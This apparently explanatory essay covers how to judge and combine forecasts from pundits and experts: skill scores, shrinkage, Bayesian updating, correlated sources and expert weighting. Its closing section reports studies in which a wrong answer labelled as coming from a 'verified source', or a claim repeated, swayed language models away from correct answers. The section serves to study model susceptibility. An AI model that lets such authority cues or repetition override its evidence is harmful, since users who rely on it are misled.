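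skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score) / (benchmark's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one who matches the benchmark gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score. Saying "no recession" every year had a Brier score of 0.128 over these 47 years, compared with 0.111 for the base rate, so its skill score is −0.15.

Another forecaster might have given a 40% chance of a recession in each of the six years when one began, and 8% in each of the other 41. Her Brier score would be 0.052 and her skill score 0.54. But because she never put the chance above 50%, a scorer who recorded only the direction of each forecast would count her as having said "no recession" every year, and would give her the same 87% hit rate as the man who actually said that.

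The base rate isn't always the right benchmark. A pundit who copies the probabilities from a good survey each quarter may well beat the base rate, but he adds nothing for an assistant that has already read the survey. To find out whether a pundit adds anything to the survey, the assistant would have to use the survey as the benchmark.

### How well past accuracy predicts later accuracy

Forecasting tournaments provide the long, comparable records that pundits lack. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) used data from two seasons of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. In 2018, 326 volunteers forecast 188 questions, such as who would win Mexico's presidential election. In 2019, 547 paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk forecast 398 questions. The researchers adjusted for difficulty by comparing each person's accuracy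 with that of others on the same question. They also tried two more elaborate measures that adjusted for timing, because forecasts get easier as the deadline approaches.

They then split each season in half by the date on which the questions resolved. On the simplest measure, the correlation between a person's accuracy in the two halves was 0.36 for the volunteers and 0.54 for the paid workers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With a basic adjustment for timing, the correlations rose to 0.40 and 0.60. Skill therefore persists, but forecasters tend to lose much of their lead. Someone who was one standard deviation better than average in the first half of 2018 could expect to be about 0.36 standard deviations better in the second.

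This gives a rough check on the prior worth 20 predictions. In the beta-binomial model, the correlation between two records of *n* predictions each is *n* / (*n₀* + *n*). The paid workers answered about 55 questions on average, or 27 per half, so a correlation of 0.54 implies an *n₀* of about 23. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) cites a higher correlation of 0.75 from the Good Judgment Project, an earlier tournament, with about 21 questions in each half. That implies an *n₀* of seven. But tournament scores use exact probabilities and compare people on identical questions, so each score is stronger evidence of skill than a pundit's hit or miss, and 20 is probably too low for pundits.

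Forecasters' records became more informative as more of the tournament's questions resolved. Before any had resolved, the researchers had only intelligence tests, questionnaires, a political quiz and personal details. In the first season, these explained 14% of the lasting differences in accuracy between forecasters. By the time 20 questions had resolved, past performance was the most useful kind of information in both seasons. In the first season, the most useful part of that record was at first the number of forecasts a person had made, and accuracy became more useful only after 40 questions.

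After 80 questions had resolved, the best model explained 57% of the differences in forecasters' accuracy in the first season but only 35% in the second. It took 200 questions to reach 53% in the second season. Himmelstein and colleagues attribute the slower rise to fewer forecasts per question. The models combined past accuracy with activity, tests and personal details, so past accuracy alone would explain less.

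A stricter test is predicting scores that weren't used to fit the models. On the last questions of the first season, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.22 for a model using tests and questionnaires, 0.41 for one using past performance, and 0.39 for one using both. In the second season, the correlations were 0.21, 0.55 and 0.54, respectively. Once forecasters had a reasonable record, adding the tests and questionnaires didn't improve the predictions.

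A forecaster's record on one subject is also an imperfect guide to his forecasts on another. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that in Tetlock's data, the correlation between experts' calibration inside and outside their specialty was 0.39. A pundit's good record on elections is therefore some evidence about his recession forecasts, but it should count for less than a similar record with the same number of predictions about the economy.

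### When a famous hit is a bad sign

Most people know a pundit's record, if at all, through one spectacular success. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) used a formal model to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor forecasting ability. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who take all the evidence into account seldom predict them. As NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains, people who overreact to a striking signal predict them more often, so they are more likely to get one right.

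An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, and an outcome is extreme if it is more than two standard deviations above average, which happens 2.3% of the time. Each forecaster sees a separate signal, which is the true outcome plus an equal amount of random noise. Because half the variation in the signal is noise, the best forecast is halfway between the average and the signal. A careful forecaster predicts that halfway value, while an overreactor predicts the value of the signal itself.

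| | Careful forecaster | Overreactor |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme events correctly predicted | 6% | 64% |
| Extreme predictions that come true | 61% | 18% |
| Average squared error, all outcomes | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If the two types of forecaster are equally common, 91% of the people who correctly predict a given extreme event will be overreactors. Among people with more correct predictions, the share is even higher if nobody counts the misses, because overreactors are about ten times as likely as the other type to get each further one right.

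Denrell and Fang found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in a Wall Street Journal survey of economic forecasters. Denrell (2013) described the results in an interview, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. In the laboratory, people who made wild but successful bets were on average the worst predictors, although others remembered them for their successes. Personality seemed to explain who made the wild predictions.

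The newspaper data covered three years of interest rate and inflation forecasts. The analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual outcomes (six) had the worst overall record, missing by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Forecasters who stayed closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate. The economist Sung Won Sohn came closest to the actual outcome in the final period, when he was one of the few to predict high inflation. He credited a visit to a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

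Denrell's conclusion that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all" is too broad. The result depends on noise, as he acknowledges when he contrasts trading stocks with the Olympic 100 metres, which nobody wins by luck. In the invented example, if the signal contained almost no noise, the overreactor and the careful forecaster would make nearly the same predictions, and correctly predicting an extreme event would no longer count against anyone. The result also concerns predictions that go against the crowd. Denrell didn't apply it to Nate Silver, who correctly predicted all 50 states in the 2012 US presidential election, because Silver was largely saying what others said, with more precision.

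The bias also depends on selecting cases by their outcome. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated an ideal forecaster and an "extremist" who always added 2.5 to the ideal forecast. Over all 10,000 outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. On roughly the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35. The bias disappears if the scorer selects cases by what the forecaster said. For a pundit famous for predicting a crash, this means finding every crash he predicted, including the ones that never came. In the invented example, that comparison would favour the careful forecaster by 61% to 18%.

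An overreactor's warnings can still be useful. His extreme predictions come true 18% of the time, about eight times the base rate, and he misses far fewer extreme events than the careful forecaster. Someone for whom missing a crash would be disastrous might reasonably listen to his warnings but ignore how confident he is in them.

### Incentives to exaggerate

A bold forecast may reflect a forecaster's incentives rather than poor judgement. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) argues that forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate if others check their forecasts only after an extreme event. Suppose a pundit believes that a recession has a 13% chance. If somebody scores him every year, he does best by saying 13%. If people look up his forecast only after a recession has begun, 13% gets a Brier score of 0.76, while 100% gets a perfect 0. The Brier score then no longer rewards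 honesty, because the average leaves out the years without a recession, when exaggerating would have worsened his score.

Audiences tend to judge forecasters in hindsight. Lerch and colleagues note that after the 2007–08 financial crisis, the public believed that the economists who had predicted it had superior ability. Forecasters who fail to warn can even be prosecuted. After the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter. The scientists won their appeal, but forecasters who remember the case have a strong reason to warn too often.

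Competition produces a similar incentive even when somebody scores every forecast. The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analysed it in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006). Suppose 50 forecasters compete to predict next year's inflation, and only the winner gets attention. They all think 3% has a 40% chance of being right and 5% has a 5% chance. If the other 49 say 3%, the last forecaster has a 0.8% chance of winning if she joins them, assuming ties are settled by a draw, and a 5% chance if she says 5%. She does better by giving the forecast she thinks is less likely to be right.

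Ottaviani and Sørensen also found that a forecaster who wants to seem well informed may instead move towards the consensus if the audience takes forecasts at face value. An unusual forecast is more likely to turn out badly wrong and make her look ignorant. So an assistant would need to know whether a forecaster gains more from standing out or from avoiding mistakes before it treats her public forecast as an exaggeration.

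These incentives complicate Denrell's evidence. He chose the Wall Street Journal survey because its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic, but the newspaper ranked them and reported how Sohn had reached his winning forecast. Some of the bold forecasters may have been trying to win, in which case their poor records reflect strategy as well as judgement. For a reader who wants accurate forecasts, the remedy is still to look at all of a person's forecasts.

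### When there is no record at all

For a pundit with no checked predictions, *n* is zero and the shrinkage formula returns the group's average, so a missing record doesn't count as a bad one. With the 50% prior used above, an unknown forecaster gets 50%, while one who was right 30 times out of 100 gets 33%. Most pundits lack a record because nobody has scored their predictions, so the lack of one isn't evidence of how good they are.

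The comparison group should be people who made similar predictions and whose accuracy has been measured. For an expert's "sure thing" about politics, Tetlock's figure of 73% is a reasonable start. For a psychologist's view on how society will change within six months, the 50.5% from the pandemic study fits better. Narrower groups are more relevant but usually have fewer scored predictions, so the assistant has to balance relevance against sample size.

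Credentials can help to define the group, but self-assessment is a poor guide. In the social scientists' forecasting project, as quoted in UCLA Anderson Review, forecasters who had published on the topic were more accurate, but those who were more confident in their expertise were not.

Other signs can then move the estimate up or down. One is how closely the forecaster agrees with a skilled crowd. Researchers measure this with proxy scoring, which uses the crowd's forecast in place of the still-unknown outcome. If the crowd gives an event probability *c* and the forecaster gives it *q*, the forecaster's expected Brier score, taking the crowd's probability as correct, is *c*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *c*)*q*². Suppose a prediction market puts a recession at 20%. A forecaster who says 25% gets 0.16, and one who says a recession is certain gets 0.80.

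This works because a crowd's average usually beats its members. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, for example, the average of 208 academic experts' forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the experts. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, tested the method on 175 people who forecast the same events in five rounds, three weeks apart. Their average proxy scores correlated with their average real Brier scores at 0.66. Proxy scores from about half the questions correlated with real scores on the rest at about 0.43, almost as high as the correlation for real scores from the same half. The method was better at identifying poor forecasters than at telling good ones from the best.

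Proxy scoring can't identify someone who knows better than the crowd. Superforecasters badly underestimated recent AI progress, so scoring people in early 2025 by their agreement with superforecasters would have penalized those who turned out to be right. The same problem applies to a result in the post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which describes a tournament on human extinction and other catastrophes. Participants who were best at predicting each other's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. The lower numbers may be more accurate, or those participants may have understood the consensus well and shared its mistakes.

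Another sign is how people revise their forecasts. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied over 400,000 predictions from the Good Judgment Project and found that the best forecasters made frequent, small revisions. In their example, a forecaster gives the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad a 25% chance of losing office by a certain date, later confirms that number, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%. Her changes of 20 and 36 points average 28 points, which is large. People who made small revisions owed their advantage to better first forecasts, which needed less correction. A pundit therefore wouldn't become more accurate just by making smaller revisions.

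The table compares these signs with a real record. Most of the correlations come from the review by Atanasov and Himmelstein, multiplied by −1 so that a positive number means greater accuracy. The last column converts each correlation *r* into the chance that the sign picks the more accurate of two forecasters, where guessing would give 50%. The formula, ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, assumes that the sign and accuracy both follow bell curves.

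| What an assistant might know | Correlation with accuracy | Picks the better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Past scores, season split at random | 0.75 | 77% |
| Past scores, earlier against later questions | 0.36 to 0.54 | 62% to 68% |
| Small revisions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Agreement with the crowd | 0.44 | 65% |
| Frequent revisions | 0.32 | 60% |
| Mentions of comparable cases in written reasons | 0.18 to 0.32 | 56% to 60% |
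| Score on a number-series test | 0.15 to 0.34 | 55% to 61% |
| Score on a political knowledge test | 0.10 to 0.20 | 53% to 56% |
| Level of education | −0.03 to 0.13 | 49% to 54% |

The converted figure for agreement with the crowd matches the result of a direct test that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe. In that test, researchers compared pairs of forecasters on 30 questions, and the one with the better proxy score was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time. The rows of the table overlap, so an assistant can't add them up. For instance, someone who starts close to the crowd's forecast will often need only small revisions.

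All these numbers come from tournaments, where people gave probabilities on questions chosen by others. Pundits rarely publish test scores, and few give enough dated probabilities for anyone to measure their revisions. But an assistant can usually see whether a column discusses comparable past cases and how far its claim is from a market or survey estimate. The invented commentator who calls a 2027 recession certain does badly on the second sign, but one forecast justifies placing him only slightly below the average for his group until someone checks his earlier columns.

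## How far a reported prediction should move a probability

An assistant that has some idea of the commentator's accuracy can use Bayes' rule to decide how far his column should move its own estimate. Suppose the chance of a recession in 2027 is 20%, and the commentator predicts one before 80% of recessions and in 60% of years without one. In 100 such years, he would give 16 correct warnings before the 20 recessions and 48 false alarms in the other 80 years. Since 16 of his 64 warnings would be right, his column should raise the assistant's estimate from 20% to 25%.

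The general form of this calculation is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the assistant reads the column, here 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a source makes a claim when the claim is true than when it is false. For this commentator it is 80% divided by 60%, or 1.33. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 1 to 3, which is 25% again.

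A second commentator also predicts 80% of recessions but raises a false alarm in only 10% of other years. His likelihood ratio is 8, so his warning moves the estimate from 20% to 67%. Both men predict the same share of recessions, so their warnings move the estimate by different amounts only because their false alarm rates differ.

| Commentator | Warns before recessions | Warns in other years | Likelihood ratio | Estimate after a warning | Estimate if he doesn't warn |
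|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual pessimist | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 25% | 11% |
| Selective forecaster | 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% | 5% |
| Unknown, one chance in ten of being selective | 80% | 55% | 1.45 | 27% | 10% |

The third row, where the commentator's type is unknown, is the usual case, and the probability after a warning is 27%. Pessimists warn in 64% of years and selective forecasters in 24%, so a warning from an unknown commentator lowers the chance that he is selective from 10% to 4%. The 27% is therefore an average of 25%, the figure for a pessimist, and 67%, the figure for a selective forecaster, with weights of 96% and 4%. Using the original weights of 90% and 10% would give 29%, which is too high.

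The last column shows that the pessimist's silence is more informative than his warning. His silence halves the odds of a recession, while a warning raises them by only a third. But an assistant that searches for recession predictions will seldom notice that a pundit has stopped making them.

### Where the two rates come from

Nobody publishes these rates for pundits, and the hit rate is nearly impossible to measure. At the pace of the past 47 years, a commentator with a 20-year career sees two or three recessions begin, which is too few to tell whether he predicts 80% of them or 40%. The roughly 17 years in which none begins are enough for a rough estimate of his false-alarm rate. That rate alone limits the likelihood ratio to at most one divided by the false-alarm rate, because nobody can predict more than 100% of recessions. If he warns of a recession in 60% of ordinary years, the ratio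 is at most 1.67, and his warning can't raise a 20% estimate above about 29%.

A hit rate can't replace these two numbers, because it depends on how likely the predicted events were to begin with. The selective forecaster's warnings come true 67% of the time when the chance of a recession is 20%, but 30% of the time when the chance is 5%, with no change in his skill. For the same reason, an assistant shouldn't raise its recession estimate to 73% when an expert calls a recession a sure thing, even though predictions made with that much certainty came true 73% of the time in Tetlock's study.

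Strong wording matters only if the commentator uses it selectively. Suppose he writes "certain" before 30% of recessions and in 5% of other years, and uses milder words the rest of the time. "Certain" then has a likelihood ratio of 6, which would raise the estimate from 20% to 60%. If he calls everything certain, the word adds no information beyond the prediction itself.

These calculations also assume that the assistant chose the commentator before knowing what he would say, but a web search for "recession 2027" finds commentators because of what they said. Suppose 50 selective forecasters write about the economy, and each has an independent 10% chance of raising a false alarm in an ordinary year. The chance that at least one of them does is 99.5%, so finding one such column is almost no evidence of a recession, however good its author. The number of forecasters who are warning of a recession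 is more useful, because an assistant would expect about five of the 50 to do so in an ordinary year and about 40 before a recession.

### Ten commentators who agree

If ten habitual pessimists all predict a recession and the assistant treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds by 1.33 ten times and reaches a probability of 82%. That would be right only if they had reached their views separately. Commentators tend to make the same errors because they read the same data releases and each other's columns.

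The correlation between their errors, *r*, measures this overlap. When *n* equally accurate people estimate a number, and the error of each has variance *σ*², the error of their average has variance *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *m* independent people it would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people that the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten commentators whose errors correlate at 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6 independent ones. If the assistant adds 1.6 times the log-odds of one pessimist's warning, instead of ten times, its estimate goes from 20% to 28%. This scaling is exact when each source's evidence follows a bell curve, but only a rough guide for yes-or-no predictions. Adding more commentators barely helps, since a hundred count as 1.66 and the limit is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Three commentators whose errors correlate at 0.1 count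 as 2.5.

Independence can make up for weaker skill when forecasts are averaged. Suppose ten good forecasters are typically off by one percentage point, with errors correlated at 0.6, and ten weaker ones are typically off by 1.5 points, with errors correlated at 0.1. The good group's average is typically off by 0.8 points, and the weaker group's by 0.65.

In *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how laypeople can choose between rival specialists, Goldman (2001) used Bayes' rule to make the same point about belief. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, hearing a claim from a thousand of them gives no more reason to believe it than hearing it from him. The same can be true of a follower who repeats only 40% of the guru's claims. If he is just as likely to repeat a false claim as a true one, his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person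 a "non-discriminating reflector".

A second source adds evidence only if it is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. That can happen if its author worked from separate evidence, or checked the first source's argument and found no flaws. Ten news articles that quote one forecasting firm meet neither condition. Ten economists who built their own models from the same government data partly meet the first, so their forecasts count as more evidence than one forecast but less than ten independent ones.

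Assistants rarely know *r* and have to guess it from clues such as a shared source or a burst of columns after the same data release. Counting the experts on each side is a poor substitute. In Goldman's example, creationists wouldn't become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them.

### Weighting experts by test questions

The formula for *m* assumes that all sources are equally good. When they are not, the assistant might give better ones more weight. In the 1980s Roger Cooke and colleagues devised the classical model, a method of doing this for technical risks. Risk analysts have since used it for volcanoes, food poisoning, melting ice sheets and other subjects. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) explains how it works.

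Each expert answers the questions that matter, plus test questions from the same field whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each quantity, she gives a median and a range that she thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If she answers ten test questions and her ranges are honest and accurate, about one true value should fall outside them. An accurate expert would have three or more outside only 7% of the time, and five or more only 0.2% of the time. Her accuracy score is a probability of this kind. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since a range wide enough to contain anything is useless. The model multiplies the two scores to get her weight, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.

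Test questions must resemble the real ones. Almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, don't work, because experts answer them no better than other people, and their answers don't predict how they do in their own field. For a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, analysts asked nine experts about quantities such as that year's commercial fish catch, which the government had yet to publish. The experts' accuracy scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45, and the analysts' weighting model gave weight to only two of them. That combination scored 0.93, while an equal-weight combination of all nine scored 0.04 and had ranges 34% wider. The median estimates were similar, so a user who only wanted a best guess would have gained little from the weighting.

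Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of 320 experts in 33 studies scored above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. Experts also can't easily tell which of their peers score well, because their ratings of one another follow years of experience and publications rather than performance on the test questions.

It is harder to show that the weights improve on a plain average, because the real questions often have no known answer. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies, but the comparison used the same test questions that had set the weights. A fairer test uses most of the questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) did this for 49 studies in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, and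 performance weights beat equal weights in 42.

The gain from performance weights depended mostly on how good the best expert was. The combined score with performance weights averaged 2.1 times the equal-weight score when the best expert's accuracy score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times when it was below. Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts could be luck, by shuffling answers at random among the experts in each panel. The differences were too large to be luck in most panels, but they estimate that luck might explain them in about a fifth. Equal weights should do as well as performance weights for those panels.

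For single best guesses, most of the improvement came from combining the experts' full ranges instead of averaging their medians. Cooke and colleagues compared averaging the medians with combining the ranges, using either equal weights or performance weights. Combining the ranges with equal weights typically cut the error by about 32%, and adding performance weights cut the remaining error by only about 12%. In one study, 48 experts guessed how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to the correct answer of 200.

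Cooke is testing his own method here, though his data are public. The evidence also comes from specialists who spent hours on carefully written questions. Pundits don't give ranges or take tests, and an assistant would have to set their weights from a handful of past predictions. Even in the formal studies, weights could be unstable. In one on ice sheets, leaving out three of the 16 test questions could move an expert's weight from zero to one.

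### Small crowds chosen by past accuracy

A simpler method avoids precise weights by ranking people on past accuracy and taking a plain average of the best few people's predictions. *The wisdom of select crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2014) tested this method in simulations and on 90 existing data sets, and found that groups of five did well in a wide range of settings.

*The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, an early draft from 2012, gives an example of how averaging helps. Five committee members forecast attendance at film screenings and miss by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people on average. If their errors are independent, follow bell curves and have no bias, the average of all five forecasts misses by only about 15, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Of the 96 adults the researchers asked, 67 expected it to miss by 30. The average of the best two members' forecasts misses by 11. The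 best member alone misses by 10, but relying on that member requires knowing who it is.

Averaging several good forecasters is safer than relying on the top-ranked one, because it only requires knowing roughly who is better. Sung Won Sohn, an economist who came first in the Wall Street Journal's forecasting ranking, placed 34th on growth and 32nd on inflation in the next half-year, on a panel of about 50. Mannes and colleagues analysed some 28,000 forecasts by members of the Philadelphia Fed's panel from 1969 to 2009, along with laboratory estimates. The averages of groups of three to six consistently beat the top-ranked individual and did at least as well as the whole panel's average. Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first three to five people.

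The method needs many sources to choose from. Soll says in *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, that it is meant for cases with 30, 40 or perhaps 100. It also doesn't account for the chance that the five most accurate people all make the same mistakes. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen addressed this by scoring people on how much they contributed to the group's accuracy. Among 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 events, weights based on contribution beat both equal weights and weights based on each person's own accuracy. An assistant may therefore gain more from a moderately accurate forecaster who disagrees with the others for good reasons than from a sixth accurate one who always agrees with them.

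### What a novice can still check

All of these methods require past scores. Goldman considers a layperson who hears two experts disagree and can't judge the subject directly. He lists five kinds of evidence the layperson might use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, ratings and credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

Goldman's layperson has trouble using experts' arguments because she can't check the premises. She may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, which is modest evidence of knowledge. A quick, polished reply is weaker evidence, because people can learn to give one without learning the subject. An assistant is better placed to judge arguments, since it can often look up the figures a column relies on.

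A credential's value as evidence depends on the people who award it. If experts who have demonstrably got things right train others, their students' diplomas are some evidence that the students will be right too. This works well for doctors and engineers but less well for political forecasters, since Tetlock found that education and experience made no significant difference to their accuracy.

A forecaster's interests are easier to find out. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may choose better drugs to study. A fund manager who has bet on a crash would probably predict one whether or not one was likely, so his prediction has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should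 barely move the assistant's estimate. If he predicts that prices will rise, against his own position, the assistant should give his prediction more weight.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of an expert's credibility. His example is an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130. Today only an astronomer can say whether it will happen, but on the day anyone there can see whether she was right. Laypeople can't check most expert claims so easily. But a correct eclipse forecast is much less likely to be luck than a correct forecast of "recession" or "no recession", because an eclipse forecast could be wrong in many more ways.

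*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) doubts that evidence about experts will reliably lead an undecided layperson to a better justified judgement. That objection is strongest for disputes that are never settled. For forecasts, the main difficulty is practical, since nobody has tracked how often the forecaster was right.

### Replacing one's judgement or weighing the expert's

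Philosophers disagree about what a novice should do with her own opinion once she has found a reliable expert. Linda Zagzebski argues that the expert's belief should replace the novice's own reasons. A patient who adjusts a good doctor's diagnosis to fit his hunches will probably be wrong more often than one who accepts it. Jennifer Lackey argues that the novice should treat the expert as an adviser and weigh the expert's opinion with her other evidence. Someone who sets aside all her own reasons has no way to notice when an authority says something absurd.

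Under Bayes' rule, replacing the assistant's probability with a forecaster's is a special case of weighing the forecast as evidence. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster has seen everything the assistant has seen and has used it well. Her probability then already reflects the assistant's evidence, so the assistant should adopt it. Adjusting it for the assistant's own reasons would count the same evidence twice, as with the ten commentators.

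The answer changes if the assistant knows something the forecaster didn't. Suppose both start from 20%. Her evidence raises her estimate to 30%. The assistant has separate evidence, such as job figures published after her forecast, that doubles the odds and would alone raise its estimate to 33%. Adopting her view gives 30%, and averaging gives about 32%. Combining the evidence gives 46%, higher than either estimate, because two separate reasons to expect a recession are stronger than one. If the assistant's 33% came from the same data as her 30%, an estimate near 30% would be about right. To choose between 30% and 46%, the assistant needs to know what her forecast was based on, which it can't learn from the number alone.

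### When the assistant forecasts as well as the experts

Deference means moving one's own probability towards what a source says because that source says it. It makes most sense when the source is the better forecaster, and it is no longer obvious that human experts forecast better than AI systems. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

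The best individual forecasters in the summer were still people. Professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. The choice of bots also mattered a great deal, since the best ten did far better than a team of all 274, which trailed the professionals by 12 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on questions about data series and questions from prediction markets. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with those of newer systems.

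Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that many of the market questions are easy to settle from records, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July so far, and that AI systems may be copying market prices. One earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but an assistant still shouldn't count an AI forecast as a second source alongside the market if the forecast mostly repeats the market price.

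Results for specialised systems also don't carry over directly to a chat assistant's quick answer. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It used several subagents, consulted 212 sources, and after five minutes and $8 gave a probability of 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. Their agreement is reassuring but doesn't show that the forecasts are right, since all three may have relied on similar evidence.

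A chat assistant that answers in a few seconds after reading two columns has done much less work. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander wrote in November that general models were only about six months behind the specialised ones and would match the best people by the end of the year. He also wrote that AI systems had done significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen to the economy if a certain party won, when researchers tested them about a year earlier, and that they had underestimated AI progress, as human superforecasters had.

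Equal accuracy is a reason to combine forecasts, since two equally good forecasters gain more from averaging than from choosing one of them. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the average has a typical error 13% smaller than either alone. Even a worse forecaster can help. Suppose a pundit's typical error on next year's growth is *k* times the assistant's, and their errors correlate at *r*. The best weight for the pundit's figure in a weighted average is

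(1 − *rk*) / (1 + *k*² − 2*rk*)

If a pundit's errors are typically twice as large as the assistant's and the correlation between their errors is 0.2, the best weight for the pundit's prediction is 14%, which reduces the assistant's typical error by about 4%. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is zero. An assistant that has done careful research can therefore ignore most pundits' bare predictions with little loss of accuracy. An assistant that has done no research should give a lot of weight to a market price or a survey average, but only a little to a single pundit's column.

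A pundit may also know something that the assistant doesn't. The head of a freight company might predict a recession because her orders fell by a third last month. Suppose such falls come before 50% of recessions but happen in only 10% of other years. The likelihood ratio is then 5, and the fall in orders raises a 20% estimate to 56%, whatever her record as a forecaster. The assistant would first have to consider whether the report is true, since she may have reasons to exaggerate, and whether one company's orders are a good guide to the economy. Her prediction adds little once the assistant has taken the fall in orders into account.

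Goldman distinguishes knowing the answers in a field from knowing its evidence and arguments, and people can know the evidence and arguments well but still get the answers wrong. A commentator with a poor record may therefore still publish a useful reason for a prediction, such as a rise in missed loan payments that the assistant had overlooked. The assistant can check that figure and update on it directly. If its estimate already took the figure into account, the commentator's argument shouldn't change the estimate, however persuasive it is.

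## How language models respond to a source's name and standing

A pundit's fame or job title should change an assistant's probability estimate only as far as it indicates the pundit's accuracy. Researchers test how language models respond to such signals by changing only the source of a claim and measuring how the model's answer changes. Some experiments found that a source's standing had a large effect, and others found almost none.

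### Conflicting facts from different sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and events. The two tables differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. Because the facts were fictional, no model could have learned the right answer in training. The researchers then credited each table to a made-up source and measured the change:

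source preference = P(first version, with sources) − P(first version, without sources)

If a model gives the first table 50% without sources and 70% with them, it favours that table's source by 20 points. Many models also favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders.

Government agencies ranked highest, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both agencies and newspapers over either kind of individual. All 13 favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. An academic title had only a weak effect. Popularity is a poor guide to forecasting skill, since the better-known experts in Tetlock's study did, if anything, slightly worse than the others.

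Repeating a claim could reverse this ranking. Schuster and colleagues showed models one claim from a government agency and a conflicting claim shared by two social media users. When each user had a separate table, all 13 models switched to the users' version, with an average shift of 34 points. When both users were named above a single table, the models still favoured the agency and the shift was only 6 points. Showing one user's table twice produced a shift of 30 points, although no additional user supported the claim.

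This is backwards, because two people who agree are better evidence than one person quoted twice. An assistant with this bias could be badly misled by a web search that returns ten articles quoting the same forecasting firm. Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

### A note from a "verified source"

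Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions with and without a note that began "According to the verified source, the answer is" and gave a wrong answer. Among the questions each model had answered correctly without the note, adding it flipped 45% of answers for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 88% for xAI's Grok-4.20. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download, fell between those figures.

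Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro changed only 0.6% of its correct answers. Kumar and Chopra regard this as a real exception, because the same wording swayed all the other models. But their scoring program could read only 77% of Gemini's answers, compared with over 90% for the others.

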